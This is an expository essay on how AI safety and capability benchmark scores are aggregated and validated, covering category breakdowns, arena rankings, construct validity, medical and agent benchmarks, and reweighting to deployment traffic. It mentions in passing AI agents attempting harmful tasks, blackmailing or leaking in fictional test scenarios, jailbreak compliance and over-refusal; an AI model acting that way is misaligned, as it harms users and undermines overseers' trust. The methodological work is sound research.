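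Luck could explain more of the averages in the table. The best score minus the worst is never negative, so random errors tend to widen the gap instead of canceling out, especially when there are many small categories. XSTest, one of the over-refusal tests, has 450 prompts in 18 categories, or 25 each. A model with a true pass rate of 90% in every category would still show an average gap of about 21 points. The 47-point gap for jailbreaks is too large for luck alone to explain. The jailbreak test with the most categories has 522 prompts in ten categories, and luck would produce a gap of about 21 points at most.

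An average can be far from every score behind it. Qwen3.5-27B has a safety alignment score of 85.6, but it scored at least 98.8 on seven of the nine tests, and 42 and 31 on the other two. All five Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters or more score low on the same two tests, so the pattern isn't a fluke of one run. The cause could be the models' behavior or how those two tests grade it, and someone would have to read the responses to find out.

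Deniz and colleagues also recalculated the overall scores of the top 15 models with six sets of weights, each meant for a different use. Four models came first under at least one set. GPT-4o came first with the weights for research and fourteenth with those for a coding assistant, largely because it had the best privacy score of any model but a poor jailbreak score. On average, switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs. The broad tiers were steadier, with one of the usual top four coming first under 82% of 10,000 random sets of weights.

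A breakdown can show that a model is weak in some area without showing why. Deniz and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy, and they treat the privacy drop as a decline from one generation to the next. However, the "GPT-5" in their data is GPT-5 Mini, while GPT-4o is the full-size model. The difference in size might account for some or all of the drop.

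### A low unsafe rate with more usable harm

A category can also look safe because the score counts failures regardless of severity. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese-language safety benchmark, C-SafeQA, and collected 37,660 responses from four models by Chinese developers. They labeled each response safe, unsafe or disputed, and recorded whether each unsafe response gave help of medium or high practical value. The table shows results for the adversarial prompts, averaged over the four models. The last column is the third divided by the second.

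| Category | Unsafe responses | Unsafe and actionable | Actionable share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.6% | 11.3% | 48% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.0% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.9% | 7.7% | 37% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.6% | 11.0% | 53% |
| Unethical content | 19.8% | 8.1% | 41% |
| Risks to minors | 18.6% | 12.1% | 65% |
| Illegal activities | 18.3% | 13.3% | 73% |

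The illegal activities category has the lowest unsafe rate but the highest rate of actionable violations. A developer who fixed categories in order of unsafe rate, starting with the highest, would get to this one last.

The two columns can diverge because "unsafe" includes responses that break the benchmark's policy without giving anyone instructions for doing harm. One such response was a faithful translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures.

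The exact order of the categories is less certain than readers might infer from the number of responses, because all the prompts derive from 269 risks, fewer than 40 per category on average, and the unsafe rates differ by only about 5 points. The order also depends on the labels, which three language models assigned to every response. A fourth model reviewed the disagreements, and human experts checked samples. Still, the gap between 37% and 73% in the last column is wide enough to make a single unsafe rate a poor measure of severity.

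An evaluator who relied on one automated judge could get different results. Yang and colleagues tested seven judges against their own labels. On adversarial prompts, the best judge caught 64% of the unsafe responses and the worst caught 23%, and how often a judge disagreed with the labels varied by harm category. A category may therefore have a low unsafe rate because the judge is bad at recognizing that kind of harm.

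C-SafeQA doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi-K2.5 is safer in real use. Overall, DeepSeek gave unsafe responses 23.6% of the time and Kimi 28.4%, but 94% of the prompts were adversarial. On the 538 prompts without an attack, Kimi gave 10 unsafe responses and DeepSeek 18. If the rates for both kinds of prompt held in a real service, Kimi would be safer as long as attacks made up less than about 22% of risky requests. C-SafeQA has no data on that share, and the difference between 10 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

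### One number for unevenness

Long lists of category scores are awkward to compare across benchmarks. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, Harmony, for how well an average represents the parts of a benchmark. They calculate it for one model at a time:

1. Sort the questions into $k$ groups. The standard method puts questions together if the model's predicted probabilities for the answers are similar, but fixed topics work too.
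2. Find each group's share of the questions, $w_i$, and the model's accuracy on it, $a_i$. The overall accuracy is $\mu = \sum_i w_i a_i$.
3. Give each group a mass $p_i$, which is larger for bigger groups and for groups whose accuracy is close to the overall figure:
$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-\left((a_i-\mu)/b\right)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\left((a_j-\mu)/b\right)^2}}.$$
4. Calculate the entropy of the masses, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and divide it by its largest possible value:
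$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The constant $b$ controls how quickly a group loses mass as its accuracy moves away from the average. It grows with the typical spread of the accuracies and is never less than 0.02. Harmony runs from 0, when one group has all the mass, to 1, when all groups have equal mass.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured Harmony on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models from five open-weight families. Harmony varied widely between benchmarks, and it tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low (a correlation of −0.785). Larger models had lower Harmony in the Qwen and Llama families but higher Harmony in Gemma and OLMo. As two OLMo models were trained on more text, their Harmony dipped and then rose steadily while their accuracy hardly changed, so a developer watching only average accuracy would have missed the change.

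Next, they removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted, often significantly, on PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research. The method may explain part of this difference, because it removes as little as 5% of the questions from a benchmark with high Harmony and up to half from one with low Harmony, and removing more questions tends to change a score more.

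The formula also gives odd results in some simple cases. Each of these invented models has an overall accuracy of 95%:

| Groups | Harmony |
|---|---|
| Ten equal groups, all at 95% | 1.00 |
| Ten equal groups, five at 100% and five at 90% | 1.00 |
| Ten equal groups, nine at 100% and one at 50% | 0.95 |
| Two groups with 90% and 10% of the questions, both at 95% | 0.47 |

The third row is Model B, which failed half of all self-harm prompts and nothing else. Its Harmony is 0.95, and it would still be 0.95 if the model failed every self-harm prompt, because a group that far from the average has almost no mass in either case. The model in the last row scores the same in every group but has by far the lowest Harmony, because the measure also penalizes groups of unequal size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that Harmony mixes size and performance, and they recommend using it alongside subgroup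 results. It may be useful for spotting lopsided benchmarks, but a safety team trying to find one dangerous category should check the lowest category score. None of the 19 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### When voters disagree

On an arena, the score depends on who votes. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 decisive votes from the Arena platform, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

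$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

The rating formula does not include who cast each vote. If German speakers prefer model A and Korean speakers prefer model B, the two ratings come out close together, just as they would if nobody could tell the models apart.

Moondra and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel out because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. (Elsewhere they put the figure at 72%.) If a share $p$ of voters prefers the more popular model in a pair, $2(1-p)$ of the votes cancel, so canceling two-thirds of them corresponds to a typical majority of about two to one. Votes would also cancel if all voters had the same tastes but each model did better on some prompts than on others.

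They also calculate, from a gap of 50 points, that the top-ranked model on Arena's website would beat the fiftieth only 53% of the time. The formula above gives 57% for that gap, but the top 50 models are close by either figure.

When Moondra and colleagues fitted a separate ranking to each language or language family, the ratings were far more spread out than in the overall ranking, and the rankings assigned higher probabilities to the actual winners. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, came last of 52 among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

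Some of this sharpness probably comes from fitting small groups too closely. Moondra and colleagues scored each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and a group needed only 50 votes to qualify. With up to 52 ratings to adjust, a ranking can match 50 votes very well by chance. In the group for creative writing in Italian, voters preferred a Llama model to a GPT-4.1 model, and OpenAI's o3 to a Nova model. The method ranked all four, even though nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. Splitting the votes by task made much less difference than splitting them by language, but there were only ten kinds of task, so those groups were generally larger and harder to overfit. A fairer test would fit the rankings on some of the votes and score them on the rest.

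Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. But a vote counts as covered if any of the five covers it, so high coverage is easy to achieve. Any ranking with widely spaced ratings, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote, even if voters had chosen at random. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that voters fall into five groups with distinct tastes.

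### Two populations, one ranking

More votes of the same kind would not solve the problem. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example with six models, $a$ to $f$, and two imaginary populations.

In the first population, 60% of people rank the models in the order $a, b, c, d, e, f$, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population consists of ten equal groups, each with a different order. Everyone in it ranks $f$ fourth, and everyone's favorite is $a$, $b$ or $c$.

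Haghtalab and colleagues chose the ten orders so that, for any pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet. An arena would therefore publish the ranking $a, b, c, d, e, f$ for both populations. If each user then tried the top three models, everyone in the second population would find their favorite, but 40% of users in the first would see only the three models they like least.

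No method could use the vote totals for each pair to distinguish these populations, however many people voted. Two votes from the same person would be enough, because everyone who prefers $f$ to $a$ also prefers $f$ to $b$ in the first population, and nobody who prefers $f$ to $a$ does in the second. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used did not identify voters, so they could not link votes in this way or separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

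Haghtalab and colleagues want a leaderboard that places a model each large group of users likes near the top. Their standard, local stability, requires that no more than $1/k$ of users prefer any given excluded model to all of the top $k$. The first population violates it at $k = 3$, because 40% of users prefer $f$ to $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the limit is 33%. Their method asks each user for several comparisons and provably keeps this share below roughly $16/k$, but at $k = 3$ that bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. In experiments that used Arena data to simulate users, the method kept the share well below its bound, while the standard ranking sometimes violated the $1/k$ limit.

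### Seven chatbots on how to vote

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, used questions about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers overall were wrong or outdated, but the rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

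If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the four chatbots other than Claude must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The overall rate of 14% would then be about twice that average and less than half of Claude's rate. The share of wrong answers that voters received is a separate figure, because it depends on how many people use each chatbot for this purpose. If most of them use ChatGPT, the share could be closer to 10%.

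Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. This interface can lack instructions and tools that the public website has. If the objection is right, the one-in-three figure describes a product that few voters use. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the public website.

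The reply counts against Anthropic's explanation, but how strongly depends on the number of questions. If the testers had asked 100 questions by each route and Claude had got a third of them wrong both times, the true error rates could still differ by about 13 points in either direction. The best check would be to ask the same questions by both routes on the same days, because a chatbot's answers may change as its sources do.

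Location may matter as much as the route. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, mail-ballot rules and polling places vary by state, county or precinct, so an answer that is right for one voter can make another miss a deadline. A chatbot with a low national error rate could still get most questions from one state wrong. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that answers can also differ between users. The researchers behind that work said it was too early for firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias, because they were still working out how to analyze their data rigorously.

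The access route also affects how to read the safety scores above. Deniz and colleagues reached commercial models through a developer interface and left the providers' content filters on to test what users encounter. Yang and colleagues ran the models on their own servers and turned off external filters where they could, to test the models themselves. An operator with different filters may see different rates than either study reported.

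## Do scores predict anything outside the benchmark?

Splitting a score by harm category, user group or access route can show where a model does badly on a test, but not whether the test measures what its name suggests. Researchers need evidence from outside the benchmark to find that out, just as they needed body scans to learn how well BMI measures body fat.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains the main kinds of validity using the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s.

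- **Convergent validity** means that a score correlates with other measures of the same construct. People who score high on the questionnaire should also score high on other depression scales.
- **Discriminant validity** means that a score does not correlate strongly with measures of unrelated constructs. A questionnaire that tracked reading ability as closely as depression would fail.
- **Criterion validity** means that a score agrees with an outcome measured outside the test. One study compared teenagers' scores with diagnoses from clinical interviews, and another tested whether the questionnaire's item on suicide predicted later attempts.

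Unlike a construct, a criterion is something people can measure directly, as Salaudeen and colleagues use the term.

Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than it seems if the tests have the same flaw. Suppose two safety benchmarks use the same judge model, which favors long replies. Write each score as

$$x_1 = \theta + m + e_1, \qquad x_2 = \theta + m + e_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's safety, $m$ is the effect of the shared judge, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors. If $\theta$ has a variance of 1, $m$ of 2 and each error of 1, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.75, although safety accounts for only a quarter of the variance in either score. Adding items would shrink the errors and raise the correlation further, but would leave the judge's bias in place. To detect the bias, an evaluator has to compare the scores with something the judge did not touch.

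### How often benchmark designers check

To find out how common such checks are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the selected papers.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they meant to measure. Among those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, which is common for terms like "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

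Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, but this count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, which comes closest to testing criterion validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

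These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### Benchmarks with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested convergence and discrimination directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal. After dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to output format, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

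Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed with one another. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with other reasoning benchmarks, so both kinds may be measuring one general ability. Safety benchmarks often didn't agree even with others of the same label. Many of these correlations were near or below zero for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content.

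Two good benchmarks can correlate weakly, because a safety concept may have several parts and each benchmark could measure a different part well. The audit in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found several parts within HarmBench. Whether or not the benchmarks are good, a buyer who treats any two "refusal" scores as interchangeable is making a mistake.

Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a label and whether they share a scoring format. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for the label. When they grouped formats into just two categories, LLM judges and everything else, sharing a label no longer predicted a higher correlation.

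Some benchmarks may not measure what they are labeled as measuring. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One of its ambiguous questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly, so a developer could raise the score by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias. OR-Bench, by contrast, fit better with other tests of over-refusal than with any capability label that Desai and colleagues tried.

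### Exam questions and patient records

Criterion validity is harder to test because somebody has to record the outcome. Hospitals already do, which allowed Alaa and colleagues to compare MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, with real cases. For each question, they took the correct drug or diagnosis and searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten notes in which a doctor's treatment plan included it. They then tested models on both the questions and the matched cases.

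| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if MedQA answer was right | Real cases, if MedQA answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

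The last column is not in the paper but follows from the others. If a model gets a share $a$ of the questions right, a share $r$ of all real cases right, and a share $\alpha$ of the cases matched to questions it got right, then its accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$\frac{r - a\,\alpha}{1 - a}.$$

The seven models' average accuracy fell from 61% on MedQA to 36% on real cases. GPT-4 dropped 43 points, while Llama 3 dropped 6 and went from second to last on MedQA to first on real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of results as modest, but the rank correlation is about zero. With so few models, the true correlation could still be strongly positive or negative.

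They also note that a model is barely more likely to solve a real case when it got the matching MedQA question right than it is overall, and conclude that the benchmark predicts clinical performance poorly. The last column is more favorable to MedQA. PMY MedLlama solved 45% of the cases matched to questions it had got right, but only about 9% of the others. The gap was at least 27 points for four of the seven models, though only about 3 for GPT-4. In this sample, MedQA results therefore predicted fairly well which cases a given model would solve, but didn't help predict which model would solve the most.

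A hospital that picked the top scorer on MedQA would have got PMY MedLlama, which solved 36% of the real cases, instead of Llama 3, which solved 48%. Claims about clinical use need results from clinical records, because a MedQA score only supports claims about exam questions. Yet 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks built from medical exams.

The drop has several possible causes. MedQA questions come with answer choices, which doctors do not get. Its patient descriptions contain only what the question requires, while real notes are full of irrelevant detail. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, which may explain much of its drop. Two patients can receive the same drug for very different reasons, so some of the matches may be poor. The models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models handle patient records,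 but other researchers could repeat the comparison with newer ones.

### Predicting one task from others

MedQA was a poor guide to which model would do best in the clinic, but benchmark scores do carry some information about performance beyond their own items. The best evidence comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), which used the results of 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between the models' rankings on any two tasks was 0.64. Larger models tend to do better at everything, but after Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation was still 0.48.

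Researchers have described such patterns with two kinds of statistical model. A factor model explains scores by a few hidden abilities, plus a separate error for each task. On this data, a standard factor model found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. This ability rose with model size. Scaling laws predict performance from size or training compute. Observational scaling laws, a newer version, compress a model's known scores into a few numbers and predict other scores from those. They do not account for errors specific to one task, such as errors from an odd answer format.

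Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. After a transformation that accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy, the score $s_{ij}$ of model $j$ on task $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,\theta_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \theta_{jk} = w_k \ln n_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is model $j$'s level of ability $k$, and $\lambda_{ik}$ is how much task $i$ depends on that ability. Part of the ability grows with the number of parameters $n_j$, and size does not explain the other part, $u_{jk}$. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ contains task-specific errors.

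This model found three abilities instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability had been a proxy for size. But a plain factor model fitted to the same transformed scores found almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change probably came mostly from the transformation. The three abilities still correlate with size, so they are only partly separated from it. The plain factor models fit the data slightly better, while the structured ones did better on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity.

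In the more useful test, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the hidden task. He then predicted how the top 20% would score on that task. One task, on sequences of events, was so hard to predict that it dominates the averages, so the last column excludes it.

| Predictor | Average squared error, 19 tasks | Without the hardest task |
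|---|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was far from significant (p = 0.64). Kearns did not test the plain factor models this way. Both score-based methods beat model size on all 19 tasks, which is a firmer result. A model's scores on some tasks therefore help predict its score on a task the method had not used, even when the model is stronger than those the method learned from.

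All 19 tasks come from one benchmark, use multiple-choice questions and ran on the same testing software, so some of the agreement may come from the shared format. None tests safety or involves real users.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Models with similar scores on a safety or knowledge test can pass different items. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA disagreed on 16% to 66% of the items. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%.

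As a baseline for those figures, two models that each got 70% of the questions right and made unrelated errors would disagree on 42% to 51% of the questions, depending on how often they chose the same wrong answer. Strong models disagree less than that, so they make many of the same mistakes, but they still disagree too often to be interchangeable. Yang and Wang point out that the models answered under fixed settings, which rules out random variation between runs, but some of the disagreement may come from questions on which a model was almost undecided.

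The pattern of errors matters when researchers use models as measuring tools, for example to label thousands of documents. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads patients' notes and records side effects. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a side effect was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors led to an estimate of 0.62, which was closer to the true effect than the estimates from two more accurate annotators. One, with 93.6% accuracy, missed side effects mostly in patients who took the drug, and the estimate was 0.37. The other, with 93.8% accuracy, missed them mostly in the other patients, and the estimate was 1.43.

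Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight models in place of the original human coders. In the first, a trial of a literacy program with 5,494 pupils, the estimated effect was 0.44 when humans graded the pupils' essays and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when the models did. The second study found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. With two of the models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the result reversed.

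Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy study, so its success on one labeling task did not carry over to the next. But the eight models ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and were not closely matched. The two reanalyses show that the choice of model can change a conclusion, but they don't show how often this happens between models with the same benchmark score.

### Seven models read the same earnings calls

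To study the choice of model on a larger scale, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave seven models from different companies the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. With the same instructions, each model scored every call on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and the clarity of the answers.

The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, but only 0.23 for the share of words that are specific (names, dates, amounts of money and so on), which should have been the most objective measure. The models had no tools, and the answers in a call averaged about 3,900 words, so the low agreement may reflect trouble with counting more than disagreement about which words are specific.

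On average, differences between calls that the models agreed on made up 34.4% of the variation in scores. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% from models responding differently to particular calls. If $T$, $P$ and $R$ are those three shares, the average of $k$ models ranks calls with a reliability of

$$\frac{T}{T + R/k},$$

where 1 is perfect. For one model this is 0.52, which matches the average correlation. For seven it is 0.88. If the level of the score matters as well as the ranking, $P$ counts as error too, and the figure for seven models falls to 0.79. Results for the individual measures follow the same pattern. Averaging all seven models reached a reliability of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking, but on only five for levels.

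Boustanifar and Mansouri also estimated how each measure relates to the change in a company's share price around the call. For sentiment and uncertainty, every model gave the same sign, although the size of the effect varied by up to 60%. For other measures, the choice of model could change both the sign and the statistical significance. Models did not agree more when only calls with high reported confidence were compared. Newer models agreed more, but a substantial gap remained.

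High agreement between models does not show that their measure is right. The models largely agreed on sentiment, but their average correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. Either measure could be wrong, and another model's ratings would not show which. Safety evaluators face the same problem when they validate one judge model by comparing it with another.

### Safety claims without an outside criterion

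Researchers have mostly compared safety tests with other tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) went further in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and compared the scores with three outcomes measured outside those benchmarks: success at simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and safety under jailbreak attacks.

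After adjustment for general knowledge, the strongest correlation was between safety under jailbreaks and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (0.72 across 19 models). Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is convergent evidence. The safety scores had no detectable correlation with customer service success, but with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62. Wang and colleagues call all three outcomes stand-ins for real-world harm.

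A model can look safe for the wrong reason, and Llama-3.1-8B may be an example. It had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. But on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents, it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, whether or not it refuses, so a small model can score well by attempting the task and failing.

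The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior, and that understanding risk requires examining real deployments. Several common safety claims have not yet been checked this way. The last column suggests how they could be.

| Claim about a model | Usual evidence | Possible outside criterion |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely gives users harmful replies | Refusal rate on test prompts | Human grading of randomly chosen real conversations |
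| It does not make users in crisis worse | Judge verdicts on self-harm prompts | Later health of users who agree to take part in a study |
| It treats groups of people alike | Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes | Its decisions on real job applications when only the name changes |
| As an agent, it keeps to its instructions | Simulated tasks and fictional scenarios | Unauthorized actions that auditors find in records of real work |
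| It gives no useful help with weapons | Refusal of requests about weapons | Trials in which people attempt a harmless substitute task with and without the model |

Researchers can't wait for enough real weapons attacks to test whether benchmark scores correlate with them, so a trial with a substitute task may be the best available criterion. It would measure how much the model helps people with the task, which is closer to measuring harm than a refusal rate is, but still not a measure of the harm itself.

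The first claim is the easiest to check, because an operator can test a benchmark's prediction against conversation logs. Yu and colleagues propose weighting a model's refusal rates by how often each topic appears in a public collection of chatbot conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, this predicts 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million messages. (The published figures for violence and sexual content, 11,500 and 1,200 per million, are wrong. Multiplying correctly gives about 1,500 and 9,000.) An operator could use software to find the roughly 500 messages per million that concern self-harm, and have people read the replies. The readers could also judge which of the 11 replies were harmful, since a kind and careful answer to someone in distress also counts as unrefused.

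Human ratings are a better criterion here than ratings from another language model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models describe themselves on a questionnaire with how they respond to prompts, and found a gap between the two. It used human ratings as the main criterion because judge models might share the biases of the models they rate.

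Even with good outcome data, a useful safety score could look worse than it is, because developers tend to release only the models that score well. If scores correlate at $r$ with safe behavior across all models, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was, a study of the released models should find a correlation of about

$$\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}.$$

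With $r = 0.7$ and $u = 0.5$, that is 0.44, which a study of 20 models would probably miss. Developers could avoid this problem by also testing the models they decided not to release, using trials and supervised work instead of real users.

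## Remedies and what each one costs

Few operators can run a clinical trial or grade thousands of real conversations before they choose a model. Most have published benchmark scores and a small budget for their own tests. They can get more than a single number from both, but each improvement costs money or makes the results less precise or harder to compare.

### The case for one number

An aggregate score takes little extra work to compute, because the responses already exist, and it lets a developer compare this year's model with last year's. Rankings based on it can also stay the same when the weights change. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) averaged the MMLU results of 15 models in three ways: with equal weight for every question, with equal weight for every subject, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The order of all 15 models was the same each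 time.

This was a mild test, since the three sets of weights were similar. The top two models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, were also about 10 points apart, and Llama was ahead in all 57 subjects, so no choice of weights could have reversed their order. Deniz and colleagues tried more varied weights, which did change the order of many models.

One overall comparison also needs far less data than many separate ones. In simulations with the same MMLU results, an evaluator drew questions at random and stopped once it was clear which of the top two models was better. The overall comparison typically took 305 questions. Keeping a separate guarantee for each of the 57 subjects took about 24,000 to 30,000, depending on the weights. The method with separate guarantees is deliberately conservative, which exaggerates the difference, but any method needs more evidence to support 57 claims than one.

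Many comparisons also produce false alarms. If an evaluator compares two equally good models in 20 independent subgroups, with a 5% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one false difference is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Medical researchers know this problem from drug trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists reasons for caution about subgroups, including multiple testing, imprecise estimates and the temptation to over-read extreme results. An evaluator who chooses one overall score in advance avoids most of these problems.

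Even a single score can mislead an evaluator who keeps checking it. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* simulated two equally good systems, stopping as soon as an ordinary 95% interval favored the first. This procedure wrongly favored the first system in 16.4% of runs, whereas 2.5% would be expected with one planned check. Other intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks, but they are wider.

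### Three averages from the same responses

Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts. It responds safely to 98% of the 700 fraud prompts, 96% of the 250 defamation prompts and 70% of the 50 self-harm prompts.

| Method | Score | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average over items | 96.1% | How many of these prompts did the model handle safely? |
| Average over categories | 88.0% | How does the model do if every category matters equally? |
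| Worst category | 70.0% | Is there a category where the model is unacceptable? |

All three scores are correct. The average over items is the most precise, but here it mostly reflects answers to fraud prompts. The average over categories gives each self-harm prompt 14 times the weight of a fraud prompt, so a few lucky answers to self-harm prompts can change it.

A safety team will naturally choose the worst category's score, but luck distorts that score most. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of 20 categories, and each category is tested with 50 prompts. The worst observed failure rate will be about 11% on average. The team can correct for this by writing new prompts for that category and measuring it again. If the rate falls back to 5%, the first result was probably bad luck.

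*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing several figures together: the usual mean, a measure of spread, a score weighted by real use where possible, and a separate test of rare but serious failures. This is sensible, although a measure of spread such as Harmony can miss a single dangerous category. The drawback is that two models can't be ranked simply when one has the better mean and the other has the better worst category, so a buyer has to decide which matters more.

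### Reweighting to a deployment's own traffic

An operator who knows what users ask can replace the benchmark's weights. If category $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the benchmark and $v_g$ of the deployment's requests, each item in it gets the weight $\rho_g = v_g / w_g$. With $y_i = 1$ for a safe response to item $i$ and 0 for an unsafe one, the reweighted score is

$$A_{\text{dep}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{g(i)}\, y_i}{\sum_i \rho_{g(i)}} = \sum_g v_g\, r_g,$$

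where $r_g$ is the share of safe responses in the category.

Suppose a bank wants to use a model as a customer assistant and has estimated what kinds of risky requests it will receive.

| Category | Benchmark prompts | Share of the bank's risky requests | Weight per prompt | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 60% | 3 | 88% |
| Harassment | 500 | 30% | 0.6 | 98% |
| Self-harm | 300 | 10% | 0.33 | 96% |

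Reweighting lowers the benchmark score from 95.4% to 91.8%, so the bank should expect 82 unsafe responses per 1,000 risky requests instead of 46. It also widens the 95% margin of error from 1.3 points either way to about 2.7, because 200 fraud prompts now carry 60% of the weight.

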